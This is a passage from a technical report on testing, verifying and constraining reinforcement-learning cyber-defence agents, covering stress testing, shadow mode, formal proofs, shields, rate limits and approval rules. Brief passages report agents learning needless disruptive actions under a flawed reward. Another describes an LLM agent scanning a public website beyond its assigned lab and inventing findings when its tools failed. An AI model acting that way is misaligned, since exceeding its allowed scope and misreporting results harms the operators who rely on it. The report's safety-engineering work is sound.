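or when a is above about 24%. On a network under attack 1% of the time, this defender would reduce the average share of messages that arrive on time by almost eight points. The organisation could still benefit by switching the agent on only after someone confirms an attack, but it would lose much of the agent's speed.

Much of this harm would not affect CAGE 2's score. Claypoole and colleagues note that, against an attacker that did nothing, a defender could score a perfect zero with any action except restore, so it could have spent the whole episode removing processes. Both of the agents they studied did nothing at almost every step, but this is evident only from the record of their actions.

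QinetiQ demonstrated the process in the transfer from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE described earlier. It ran the same agent in both environments using ARCHON, software that connects agents to environments and collects data for evaluation. The demonstration revealed problems that testing in one simulator would have missed.

The public account comes from the evaluator itself. It gives no scores or pass mark and does not name the six phases, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the process is. Near the end of the programme, Frazer-Nash reported that the process was still being documented. QinetiQ was independent of the companies that trained the agents, but it had also built both environments and the tools for measuring performance. If PrimAITE and PalisAIDE shared a mistaken assumption about users, an agent could pass in both because of it.

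According to Frazer-Nash, the evaluations also gave developers feedback for improving their agents, but each round of feedback makes the test scenarios more familiar. A final evaluation would need scenarios for which the developers had never received results. QinetiQ lists frameworks for accepting agents among the work still to be done, so even a complete set of results would not settle how much evidence is enough for a particular action.

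### Searching for failures

If failures are rare, most ordinary test episodes only confirm that the agent works in ordinary conditions. Engineers can save time by searching for the conditions that make it fail. Adaptive stress testing, a method that researchers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, treats this as a reinforcement learning problem. The agent under test stays fixed, and a second learning program controls the chance events around it, such as false alarms, delays and users' logins. It looks for the most likely sequence of events x₁, …, x_T that ends in a failure by maximising

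log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T),

where p(xₜ) is the probability of each event given what has happened so far. A large penalty applies if the episode ends without a failure, and usually shrinks the closer the episode came to one.

For example, suppose a defender isolates the billing server after three particular false alarms, each with a probability of 0.001, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in a billion. The defender also isolates the server if one false alarm, with a probability of 0.01, coincides with a backup job, with a probability of 0.02. The search would favour this second failure because its probability is one in 5,000. Developers then learn about the failure they are more likely to meet and the exact steps that reproduce it.

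The search finds individual failures and does not add up the probability of all of them. For that, testers can use importance sampling, which makes the dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. If p(x) is the true probability of an episode and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator, the estimated failure rate is the average over all n episodes of

F(x) × p(x) / q(x),

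where F(x) is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent shuts down a site when three sensors raise false alarms in the same episode, and each sensor independently raises one in 1% of episodes. The true failure rate is one in a million, so ordinary testing would take about a million episodes to produce one failure. If testers raise each sensor's false-alarm rate to 50%, one episode in eight fails, and a thousand episodes contain about 125 failures. To recover the true rate, testers weight each failure by (0.01/0.5)³, or eight in a million. Multiplying this weight by the one-in-eight failure rate gives one in a million.

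But the calculation is correct only if the sensors fail independently. If a software update sets off all three at once in one of every 10,000 episodes, the true failure rate is about 100 times the estimate. Running more simulations under the same assumption would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

A related method, splitting, divides a rare failure into stages. Testers might save every simulation in which the attacker leaves the user subnet, restart from those points, then save and restart again when the attacker reaches the operational server. If the attacker passes the first stage in one run out of 100, the second in one out of 50 and the last in one out of 20, the whole attack succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a rate testers could estimate with a few thousand runs. Simulators can save and restart a network easily, and emulators can do it more slowly with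 virtual machine snapshots.

These probabilities are meaningful for sensor faults and users' habits, but much less so for an attacker, who may choose the most damaging sequence because nobody expected it. Testers therefore also need to search for the strongest attack, however improbable, as they do when measuring exploitability. Human attackers are useful because they can try things that a search program's developers left out. Frazer-Nash announced that Accenture would carry out ARCD's first human attack exercise, against an agent in an emulated environment, but the announcement came before any results.

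All of these searches can miss failures. They cannot find a dependency that the simulator leaves out, and a search may find nothing because it was a poor search. Finding a failure is much more useful than finding none, since developers can reproduce it, correct the agent and keep the case as a test for every later version.

### What a policy responds to

Agents with similar scores can also behave very differently. Cardiffuni beat Mindrake only narrowly in every CAGE 2 test with an active attacker, and the attacker's successes looked similar against both. To see how each agent defended the network, Claypoole and colleagues modified the evaluation script to record the true state of each host before every defensive action, which let them match actions to changes in the network.

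Mindrake relied mainly on decoys. Cardiffuni relied on inspecting hosts and on Remove, which clears an intruder with ordinary user access. About 56% of Cardiffuni's actions were Removes, but fewer than one in 200 of those (0.26% of all its actions) were on a host where an intruder had that access. CAGE 2's reward function gave the agent no reason to avoid unnecessary Removes. An operator would want to know this before giving the agent permission to stop programs on a real network.

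Both agents also used stronger measures than they seemed to need. About 65% to 70% of their restores were on hosts where the intruder had only user access. According to Claypoole and colleagues, Remove would have worked on these hosts without the penalty. The simulator may partly explain this behaviour. Emerson and colleagues found that several defensive actions in the original CAGE 2 software did not work as intended, and they think its bugs probably influenced the agents' strategies. An agent may have learned to restore hosts because Remove was unreliable in the simulator, in which case it would keep doing so on a network where Remove works.

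The same records also showed that the agents usually cleared an intruder within one or two steps, and that decoys blocked up to 94% of the attacks that would have immediately given the intruder full control of a host. These findings allow rough predictions, such as that either agent will respond to an intrusion in the enterprise subnet with an immediate restore. But they describe behaviour against CAGE 2's scripted attackers, and the agents might behave differently against other attackers.

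Testers can also examine a policy by changing its inputs. For an observation o and the action a that the agent prefers, they flip one bit i at a time and calculate

Δᵢ = π(a | o) − π(a | o with bit i flipped).

Suppose an agent isolates the file server with a probability of 0.95. If flipping the bit that reports an attack on that server lowers the probability to 0.10, the agent is responding to relevant evidence. But it may have learned a quirk of the simulator if the probability falls to 0.40 when a bit about an unrelated workstation is flipped. Flipping each of the 52 bits in each of 1,000 recorded observations takes 52,000 runs of the policy, which a computer can do in seconds.

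This test misses behaviour that depends on combinations of bits. An agent might ignore a change to either of two bits alone but shut down a subnet when both change. Testing all 1,326 pairs of bits is manageable, but there are over 20 million groups of six. Many of the altered observations could never occur, so a strange response to them may not matter.

A tester can also train a small decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that a person can read, to imitate the agent's policy. If the tree chooses the same action as the agent 98% of the time, it is a useful summary. But the other 2% may include the unusual situations in which the agent does the most harm, so the tester should examine those disagreements first.

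ARCD funded several projects on explaining agents' choices. Frazer-Nash reported in 2023 that the research allowed users to understand "a surface level reason for a given action" and what an agent understood about its context. Such a reason can help a tester decide what to examine next, but it gives little assurance about untested situations.

### From exercises to live data

Developers can test an agent in stages before deploying it on a live network. In simulation, they can run enough episodes to estimate failure rates and search for rare failures, but only for the events the simulation models. Emulation can reveal commands that fail, take too long or affect the wrong machine, but its users and attackers are still imitations, and developers can run far fewer episodes.

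An exercise adds people to the test, so it can show whether operators understand an agent's actions or undo them by mistake. At NATO's 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise in Tallinn, Blakely, Billings and colleagues tested how much a prototype agent helped human operators (*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*). Each of six teams had to pursue its own objectives while stopping the others from achieving theirs, and part of the work was monitoring a simulated power grid. But participants in an exercise expect to be attacked, so the results provide little evidence of how the agent behaves during months of ordinary work.

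Shadow mode fills some of that gap. The agent receives live data from the real network and chooses its actions, but the software only records them, so they cannot interrupt anyone's work. The record shows how often the agent would have intervened on an ordinary day, and whether real logs contain values that its software cannot read. With 1,000 alarms a day, a month in shadow mode yields 30,000 decisions. If analysts disagree with 5% of them, people have 50 cases a day to examine, many of which a simulator might never have produced.

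Shadow mode cannot show the effects of actions that the agent never took. If the agent would have isolated the file server, nobody learns whether this would have stopped an intruder. Analysts can infer some of the effects from traffic records. If the billing server fetched its price list from the file server an hour later, isolation would have cut that connection. But analysts can't tell whether the billing server would have found the list elsewhere, or how long staff would have taken to notice.

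The later decisions in the record are also unreliable. Suppose an agent that acts once a minute decides at nine o'clock to isolate a workstation. Because the isolation isn't carried out, the alarm continues, and by ten o'clock the record may contain 60 decisions to isolate the same machine. In live use, the agent might have made that decision once and then made different decisions on the altered network. Developers could model the effect of the isolation and feed the agent the results, but they would be testing it in a simulator again. Attackers don't react to the agent in shadow mode either, because it does nothing they could notice.

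Records of what human analysts did can help a little in predicting the effects of an agent's actions. If analysts isolated some servers after a certain type of alert and left others running, the outcomes give some idea of what isolation does. But analysts probably isolated the servers that looked worst, so a simple comparison would be misleading. And if they never isolated the billing server, the records contain no example of what happens when someone does.

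An organisation eventually has to let the agent act in order to observe its effects. It might start with a limited release, in which the agent controls a small group of machines and can take only a few actions that are easy to reverse. This can reveal broken dependencies and user complaints that no earlier stage could produce. If the organisation picks the machines at random and compares them with similar ones that the agent does not control, it can also separate the agent's effects from ordinary faults.

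A small release can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose an agent wrongly isolates each machine once in 10,000 days on average. If it is released to 100 machines for 30 days, the chance of seeing even one such error is about 26%. On 20,000 machines, the same agent would make about two such errors a day. By the rule of 3/n, the organisation would need 30,000 machine-days, or 1,000 machines for a month, to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem before the wider release.

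Organisations also tend, with good reason, to choose unimportant machines for a trial, but testing an agent on 1,000 receptionists' computers provides no evidence about how it will behave on a billing server. A small trial also cannot show what happens when many agents respond to the same event, as in the example of the gateways that all slowed down in an emergency. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023) therefore lists two rounds of testing and certification before deployment, one for individual parts and one after engineers have put them together. A limited release would similarly need a new trial each time the agent gains control of a different kind of machine or begins to work alongside other agents.

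## Proving limits on behaviour and enforcing them at run time

An agent that completes 300,000 test episodes without a failure may still shut down a vital server once in every 100,000 episodes. An organisation that can't accept this risk can try to guarantee that the agent never takes certain actions, without having to predict the rest of its behaviour.

One example of a limit is the rule "never isolate the domain controller while its backup is down". The domain controller is the server that checks logins, and the backup is a second server that can take over. If both are out of reach, nobody can log in, including the administrators who would have to repair the damage. Developers can try to prove that the trained policy obeys this rule, or they can place software between the agent and the network to block any command that would break it.

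### Checking one rule against every observation

Formal verification uses a program called a solver to prove that a policy has a stated property for every input in a set, including untested inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the usual form of the problem. Developers supply the policy f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and the solver looks for an x in X such that f(x) is in Y.

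For the domain controller, f turns an observation into a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. X contains every observation in which the backup reads "down", whatever the other readings are. Y contains every set of scores in which "isolate the domain controller" has the highest score. If the solver finds an observation in X whose scores are in Y, developers have an exact case to correct. If it shows that no such observation exists, the policy can't choose that action while the backup reads "down".

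This works only if the agent always takes its top-scoring action. A stochastic policy normally gives every action some probability, however small, so the claim that the agent never takes a particular action would be false.

Neural networks can take a lot of computation to verify because of their structure. Many policies are built from units that pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Once the solver fixes which units pass on their input, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But a layer of 64 units has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 18 quintillion, and each further unit doubles the number. Solvers can usually discard most patterns early, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network, and no known method avoids this.

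A faster approach calculates the range of scores that a whole set of inputs could produce. *Smart Grid Security*, a 2024 paper on defending electricity grids, uses this approach to check whether the range of a trained defender's network outputs overlaps the unsafe set. The calculated range may be wider than the true one, however. Suppose the score for isolating minus the score for waiting is u − v − 0.6, where the units u and v both equal the alarm level, which lies between 0 and 1. The true difference is always −0.6, so the agent never isolates. But a solver that tracks each unit separately combines the highest u with the lowest v and gets an upper limit of 0.4, so it can't rule out isolation. If it splits the alarm level into a lower and an upper half, the limit is −0.1 in each, which proves that the agent never isolates.

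In CAGE 2, splitting an input means fixing one bit as 0 or 1. A solver that split every bit would have to check the same 4.5 quadrillion observations that testers cannot list, and each extra host would multiply that number by 16.

Developers may also want to know every situation in which the policy is unsafe, which is harder still. Marzari and colleagues report that, on an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs, while a sampling method took 0.3 seconds and covered 90.5% of them. That coverage is good enough to guide retraining, but the unsafe inputs it misses could include one that leads a cyber-defence agent to take down the domain controller.

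A completed proof covers the policy and its inputs, but the network may not match either. If the monitoring tool keeps reporting the backup as "up" for ten minutes after the backup fails, the agent may isolate the domain controller without contradicting the proof. The agent may also switch off the port that connects the domain controller to everything else, if nobody included that action in Y. Even if the isolation was permitted, the backup may fail a minute later.

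Proving limits on the behaviour of language-model agents is mostly infeasible for now. According to the survey, their architecture violates the assumptions behind many solvers, and existing methods scale poorly to models that large.

### Proofs that include the attacker's next move

To rule out the case in which the backup fails later, a proof has to cover sequences of events, and for that it needs a model of the network and the attacker. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, treat defence as a game in which attacker and defender take turns. For the domain controller, the calculation would run as follows:

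1. Mark every state in which the domain controller is isolated and the backup is down.
2. Mark every state in which it is the attacker's turn and at least one of his moves leads to a marked state.
3. Mark every state in which it is the defender's turn and all of its moves lead to marked states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to mark.

If the network's starting state is unmarked, at least one defence can follow the rule indefinitely against the modelled attacker. The calculation also produces a shield, a table of the actions that keep the network in unmarked states.

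Suppose the attacker can disable the backup in one move. Step 2 then marks the state where the domain controller is isolated and the backup is still running, because the attacker can break the rule on the next turn. The shield therefore forbids isolating the domain controller even while the backup works, whereas a check of that decision alone would have allowed it.

The time this takes is proportional to the number of states and moves, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of hosts. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's model, each host is clean, compromised, detected, isolated or destroyed. Ten hosts have about 9.8 million combinations of these conditions, and 20 hosts have about 95 trillion.

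The model also assumes that the result of every action is certain and that both sides can see the whole state. A real defender seldom knows which machines an intruder controls, so it may not know which row of the table applies. The analyst must also specify what the attacker can do. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that restricting the attacker never shrinks the set of defensible states, so an evaluator can obtain a favourable certificate by assuming a weak enough attacker.

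Even within the model, a network can be proved safe and still be poorly defended. The researchers tested a small network and four variations of it, and all five passed. But when a learning opponent attacked two layouts with nearly identical structural profiles, an average of 22.7% of hosts stayed clean in one and 80.7% in the other. A failed certificate may be more useful in practice, because it shows that no amount of training would produce a safe defender for that model.

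### Policies that people can read

Developers can make verification easier by choosing a simpler kind of policy. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes extracting a short program that approximates a neural network's choices. The method keeps the neural network for its performance and uses the program, which is easier to verify, as a shield. The experiments covered control systems, such as those of vehicles, where a short formula can often describe good behaviour. An agent defending a computer network may need a much longer program.

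A behaviour tree makes only the upper levels of the decision readable. It arranges conditions and actions in branches and runs from the root at every step. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order and fails as soon as one fails, while a "fallback" node tries its branches until one succeeds. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, built a CAGE 2 defender this way. Suppose the attacker has been exploring the user machines, as the scripted Meander attacker does, and then heads straight for the operational server like B-Line. The tree handles the change as follows:

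1. A condition checks whether the current defence strategy still fits. It fails, so the fallback node runs the strategy selector, a neural network that reads the last five observations and labels the attacker as Meander or B-Line.
2. The tree runs the controller trained against B-Line, another neural network, which chooses a response.
3. Further conditions check what kind of response this is, and only the matching branch runs. One branch monitors or analyses, one places a decoy according to a fixed rule, and one removes malicious software or restores a host.
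4. The result passes back up to the root, and the next step begins.

An operator can follow this as it happens and see, for example, that the agent has just changed its assessment of the attacker. The tree also shows what the agent can't do, because it can only take actions that appear in a branch. But the tree doesn't show why the controller restores one server rather than another. The controller's network has a single layer of 64 units, small enough that a solver might be able to prove limits on its behaviour. The strategy selector would be harder because it has a memory, and a solver would need to work out which memory contents real events could produce.

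The researchers used an evolutionary search to find the tree's structure, testing candidates in a simplified fire-containment game. The best tree scored −19.45, the same as one written by an expert, so the search saved labour but did not improve the design.

In CAGE 2, the researchers compared the tree with Cardiffuni, the competition winner, over 1,000 episodes in which the attacker switched from Meander to B-Line between steps 10 and 30. Cardiffuni's average score was −32.03 and the tree's was −19.56, a 39% smaller loss. A version given the time of the switch scored −17.84, so the learned selector achieved most of the possible gain. The tree did slightly worse than Cardiffuni against attackers that used one strategy throughout.

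The improvement probably comes from the selector, though Potteiger and colleagues present it as evidence for behaviour trees. Cardiffuni identified the attacker only once, at the start, and an ordinary program could have repeated that check without a tree. The selector also had to recognise only two attackers, both of which appeared in its training.

The tree does make additions easy. In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) added nodes that predict the attacker's last action. They trained these nodes on the attacker's true actions, which they could get from the simulator but could not get from a real network.

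### A behaviour tree on the attacker's side

In the experiments by Potteiger and colleagues described earlier, attackers gained a stealthy exploit and the ability to flood services. The researchers used a behaviour tree to reward the attacker for flooding at least three machines, then for breaking into the enterprise subnet, reaching the operational server and disrupting it. The table shows how KEEP, the graph-network defender, performed against these attackers before and after retraining.

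| Attacker's new abilities | Score before | Steps with server disrupted | Score after | Steps with server disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | 0% | −35.9 | 0% |
| Flooding | −392.4 | 43% | −21.3 | 0% |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 | 71% | −55.2 | 8% |
| Both | −894.1 | 63% | −39.7 | 0% |

Retraining only slightly reduced performance against the old attackers. With both new abilities in use, KEEP's score fell from −14.9 to −21.2 against B-Line and from −16.8 to −18.8 against Meander.

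Cardiffuni did worse. Even without new abilities, the trained attacker disrupted the operational server in 66% of steps, whereas B-Line and Meander never did. The researchers did not test their own behaviour-tree defender. It may well share Cardiffuni's weakness, because it also relies on one controller for each of two known attackers and uses the Cardiff team's network design. Making a policy's structure readable does not protect it against an attacker that none of its branches covers.

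### Limits at work in one incident

Proofs and readable policies are used before deployment, while masks, shields and other run-time limits apply to each decision as the agent makes it. Suppose a company has 400 workstations, and its backup domain controller is down for maintenance one night. At 02:00 ransomware starts running on a workstation, and the intruder also has an administrator's password.

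The agent's policy gives a probability of 0.6 to isolating the domain controller, 0.3 to resetting the password and 0.1 to waiting. A mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses:

π′(a | o) = π(a | o) m(a, o) / Σ π(b | o) m(b, o),

where m is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, and the sum covers every action b. With the backup down, isolating the domain controller gets a 0, so the agent resets the password with probability 0.75 and waits with probability 0.25. Mixing the policy with a second one, as Mujtaba and colleagues did, would only have made the isolation less likely. This one-line mask guarantees the same single-step rule that a solver might take hours to prove, and it also works for stochastic policies. The proof is still useful for finding out how often the agent would depend on the mask.

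Someone has to write the rules that set m. Hicks and colleagues relay a suggestion to describe each action's preconditions in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and derive the masks from those. For a language-model agent, which can compose commands that nobody has listed, it is safer to list what is allowed. Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, learned this when he asked an agent to survey a practice website in his home lab and it surveyed the public copy on the internet instead. He fixed this by restricting the agent to the lab's addresses and a few approved tools. The agent had also invented findings when its tools failed, which no limit on its actions could prevent, so he made it return the tools' raw output as well.

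At 02:03 the agent orders the isolation of the whole server subnet. The mask permits this because the action does not mention the domain controller, which is in that subnet. A shield placed after the agent can work out the order's effect and replace it, for instance by isolating every server in the subnet except the domain controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the 2017 paper that brought the idea into this field, describes shields that list the safe actions before the agent chooses, like a mask, and shields that overwrite an unsafe choice afterwards. Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021), in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, put a solver inside a cyber-defence agent's decision loop to check its choices against safety requirements. They report that, in a simulated system, the agent defeated varied attack strategies in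 99% of cases.

An agent should preferably train with its shield in place. A defender that has always relied on isolating the domain controller may have no good second choice when a mask takes that option away. The 2022 paper *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested training with and without a shield in a simple computer game. The agent trained with a shield won 96 games out of 100, and the one trained without it won 54.

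### What a shield has to know

The shield could protect the domain controller because someone had specified which subnet that server is in. If nobody has specified that the billing server needs the file server for its nightly price list, the shield won't stop the agent from isolating the file server. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* that most shielding methods need such knowledge in advance. Their shield instead learns a model of the system while the agent trains. This greatly reduced the number of harmful events but could not prevent them all, because the shield has to learn from some of them.

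A shield with a wrong model can also forbid the best response, as *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) mentions. If the shield rejects every available action, the agent in that paper falls back on a default policy. For a network defender, the obvious default is to do nothing, which may be the worst choice during an attack.

Some shields allow a small risk instead of none. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent crossing a grid with slippery ground and lava. The safety threshold, set at 0.01 or 0.001, determined how far from the lava the agent had to stay. Small risks add up over a long deployment. If each permitted action had an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would cause at least one outage on 63% of days.

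### Rate limits and rollback

By 02:05 the ransomware is spreading and the agent is isolating workstations. The company allows it to change at most ten hosts a minute. If the alarms are false and an analyst needs 15 minutes to respond, the agent can wrongly isolate at most 150 workstations, whereas without the limit it could isolate all 400 within seconds. But if nobody responds, the agent can isolate all 400 in 40 minutes without exceeding the limit. To prevent this, the company would need a second limit on how many workstations can be off the network at the same time.

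In a real attack, the same limit could make containment impossible, even if it seems generous on an ordinary day. Suppose the agent can isolate only ten infected machines each minute, and every infected machine that remains then infects one more. If n machines are infected at the start of a minute, 2(n − 10) are infected at the start of the next. An outbreak of 18 machines shrinks to 16, 12, 4 and then none, while an outbreak of 22 grows to 24, 28, 36 and 52. The agent therefore has to start before the outbreak passes 20 machines.

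Automatic rollback reverses an action if something goes wrong after it. For example, an agent isolates a print server, which stops a warehouse from printing delivery labels. A health check detects the failure and reconnects the server, but the warehouse has still lost three minutes' work. That hardly matters for labels, but a similar interruption could matter for a hospital's drug records.

An intruder who controls a server the agent has just isolated can exploit rollback just by making the health check fail, because the company's own software will then reconnect the server. In ten minutes at 100 megabits a second, the intruder could copy out 7.5 gigabytes, and isolating the server again would not get the data back. The company could require a clean scan before reconnecting any server, but a healthy server would then stay disconnected for longer.

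### Detecting unfamiliar observations

At 02:12 the agent receives a combination of readings that never occurred in training. An out-of-distribution detector can flag this, transfer control to a playbook that isolates only machines with a ransomware alert, and page an analyst.

Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) added such a detector to the behaviour-tree defender in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*. They ran the defender for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each scripted attacker and recorded every transition (an observation, the defender's action and the next observation). At run time, the detector looks up the latest transition's probability in that record and raises an alarm if it is at or below a threshold ρ.

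When ρ is zero, the detector flags only transitions that never occurred in the record. Against the attackers it had trained on, it raised a false alarm in 15 of 1,000 Meander episodes and one of 1,000 B-Line episodes. At one step a minute, the higher rate would produce one such episode about every five days, which an analyst could easily handle. But when the researchers raised ρ to 0.00001, the detector flagged all 1,000 Meander episodes and 782 of the B-Line episodes.

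Such a jump is plausible because each episode has 100 steps, any of which could be rare enough to be flagged. If the probability is a transition's share of the million recorded, the higher threshold flags any transition recorded ten times or fewer. Even if only 1.5% of steps were that rare, about 78% of episodes would contain at least one. A real network produces far more varied observations than CAGE 2, and ordinary events such as software updates could produce unfamiliar observations every day. The false-alarm rate on a real network would probably be much higher, even with ρ at zero.

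The detection rate is less clear, because Samaddar and colleagues give no overall figure. They report that when the attacker switched from Meander to B-Line, the detector raised an alarm at the next step, and they plot five episodes in which this happened. With its automatic response switched on, the detector flagged between zero and two transitions per episode. In an episode with none, it would have missed a switch, unless the attacker never switched. The detector flagged many more transitions when the defender had no policy for the new attacker.

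The paper argues that a trustworthy agent should hand unfamiliar situations to experts, but the tested agent restores the affected machine automatically. This worked well in the simulator, where it brought the defender back to familiar states. On a real network, each false alarm would erase someone's recent work.

The detector also measures how unfamiliar an observation is, not how dangerous it is. An exploit that monitoring misses nine times out of ten often leaves the observation unchanged, so the detector may have nothing unusual to flag. An attacker can also create strange but harmless traffic to make the agent hand over to the playbook, whose responses are easier to predict.

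### When the forbidden action is the right one

At 02:20 the analyst logs in and finds that the intruder has taken over the domain controller and is using it to send the ransomware to every workstation. Isolating the controller would lock everyone out until the backup returns but would stop the attack. The agent gave this action a probability of 0.6 at the start, and the mask has blocked it for 20 minutes.

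The mask worked as intended. Its rule is a good one for the case its designers had pictured, in which the domain controller is healthy and the agent is mistaken. They could add an exception for a compromised domain controller, but an intruder who can fake the signs of a compromise could then trick the agent into locking everyone out. Without the exception, the company depends on an analyst who can override the mask without logging in through the domain controller.

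## Deciding which actions an agent may take without approval

In the ransomware example, the agent waited 20 minutes to isolate the domain controller because only a person could lift the restriction. An organisation has to decide beforehand which actions the agent may take immediately and which need a person's approval, and security specialists disagree about which actions should need it.

### How fast attackers move and how fast defenders notice

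The main argument for letting agents act without approval is the speed of attacks. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* put the average "breakout time" of criminal intrusions, the time between an attacker's first access and their move to another machine, at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated response, and its figures cover only intrusions it observed. Still, an analyst who needs 15 minutes to answer a page would be too late to stop the fastest attackers from reaching a second machine.

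AI is probably shortening these times. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company GitLab, cites Anthropic's finding that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work in the 2025 campaign described earlier, with fewer than seven human interventions. In November 2026 the security company Infrawatch was tracking 10,848 services that ran autonomous attack frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. These frameworks began as legitimate testing tools, so some of the services may belong to testers.

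Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, another opinion piece, concludes that the time defenders spend validating and escalating an alert has itself become a weakness. It still sets conditions for autonomy: the agent must have information about what depends on each machine, its authority must start narrow and grow as it earns trust, and staff must understand its decisions and be able to reverse its changes quickly.

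The opposing view is that an unproven agent can do more damage than the intruder. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million machines, and 12% of the defences that *COHORT*'s full system wrote broke a connection. Some vendors who favour faster defence share this worry. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, expects security teams working at human speed to struggle, but warns that a wrong defensive action in a hospital or factory can be as disruptive as the attack.

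Evidence also suggests that approval is seldom the slowest part of a response. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the intruders it investigated in 2024 had spent a median of 11 days inside a network before anyone detected them. Faster approval would not have helped during those days. It matters most when an attacker has been detected and is about to do something destructive, such as starting ransomware.

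Basic precautions might prevent more harm than faster responses. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, which summarises the 2026 annual review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that 88% of incidents among large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that the NCSC had not seen AI enable a new class of attack in real use. This is a good reason to fix old weaknesses first, but organisations that have done so will still face some fast attacks.

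### A rule for acting at once

The two sides are partly disagreeing about numbers. Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, D the damage that acting at once avoids compared with waiting for a person, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better on average if

p × D > (1 − p) × C,

or, rearranged, if p is greater than C / (C + D).

If D is £200,000 and C is £20,000, the threshold is 9%. With the detector described earlier, about one alarm in a hundred is genuine, so the agent should wait. If a second inspection, whose errors are unrelated to the detector's, confirms the alarm, p rises to about 91% and the agent should act.

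Now suppose that a wrongful action also has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs £5 million. This adds £50,000 to C and raises the threshold to 26%. If an alarm is genuine 15% of the time, the agent should now wait, although it should have acted under the first estimate, which left out the outage. If the chance of an outage is only 0.1%, the threshold is 11% and the agent should act.

The decision can depend on whether a mistaken action has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, and few organisations could know which. By the rule of 3/n, an organisation would need to see 3,000 mistaken actions without an outage to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.1%. At one mistaken action a day, that would take more than eight years. Organisations can more easily begin with actions that could not plausibly cause a £5 million outage, such as isolating one receptionist's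 laptop.

D, the damage done while the agent waits for approval, depends on how quickly a person can respond. If the damage grows by £10,000 a minute and an analyst takes 20 minutes, D is £200,000. If the company hires a night shift that responds in two minutes, D falls to £20,000 and the threshold for acting without approval rises from 26% to 78%. Better staffing can replace some autonomy, but no analyst will reliably respond before an attacker who needs 27 seconds.

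The rule also assumes that the person always recognises a false alarm. If reviewers wrongly approve a fraction h of the actions that false alarms prompt, waiting avoids only part of the cost, and acting at once is better if

p × D > (1 − p) × (1 − h) × C.

When h is 0.5, the threshold falls from 26% to 15%. Careless reviewers weaken the case for waiting for approval, even though the agent is no safer.

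Organisations can also easily misjudge p and C. A value of p measured on ordinary days is too high when an attacker is deliberately provoking false alarms. A hospital that counts only its own losses in C leaves out the harm to patients it turns away.

### The NCSC's case for starting with the lowest risks

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why defenders have found AI harder to use than attackers have. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Attackers mostly need answers to technical questions, such as whether they have an exploit for a particular flaw.

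In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's argument that automated tools suit attackers because success is obvious: the exploit works, or the malware contacts its operator. Defenders often have no such signal. The designers of the reward functions described earlier faced the same difficulty when they had to decide what counts as a good defence. Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect, where a patch may take down the staff's remote access or a firewall rule may break a business function. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

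He called this "an inconvenient truth", because AI-enabled attacks may grow while automated defence struggles to keep up. He did not conclude that defenders should avoid agents. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that he advised them to treat their organisation's constraints as part of the problem to be solved, rather than copy how attackers use agents. Security teams already work this way in some areas. They test applications before release, and monitoring centres settle legal questions and copy data out of live systems before their analysts look for intruders.

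The NCSC proposes judging each defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and automating the lowest-risk actions first. These often involve advising a person without changing any system. Chismon's example is an AI that summarises threat intelligence for analysts.

In the earlier examples, the criteria would probably let an agent isolate a receptionist's laptop before they let it restore a billing server. Isolating the laptop affects one person and is easy to reverse, while restoring the server could interrupt payments and erase recent records. The criteria can also conflict. Blocking a web domain is easy to reverse, but if an agent blocks it for a whole country, a single mistake affects millions of people. The risk also depends on how often the agent repeats an action, because isolating 400 laptops at once is much more disruptive than isolating one.

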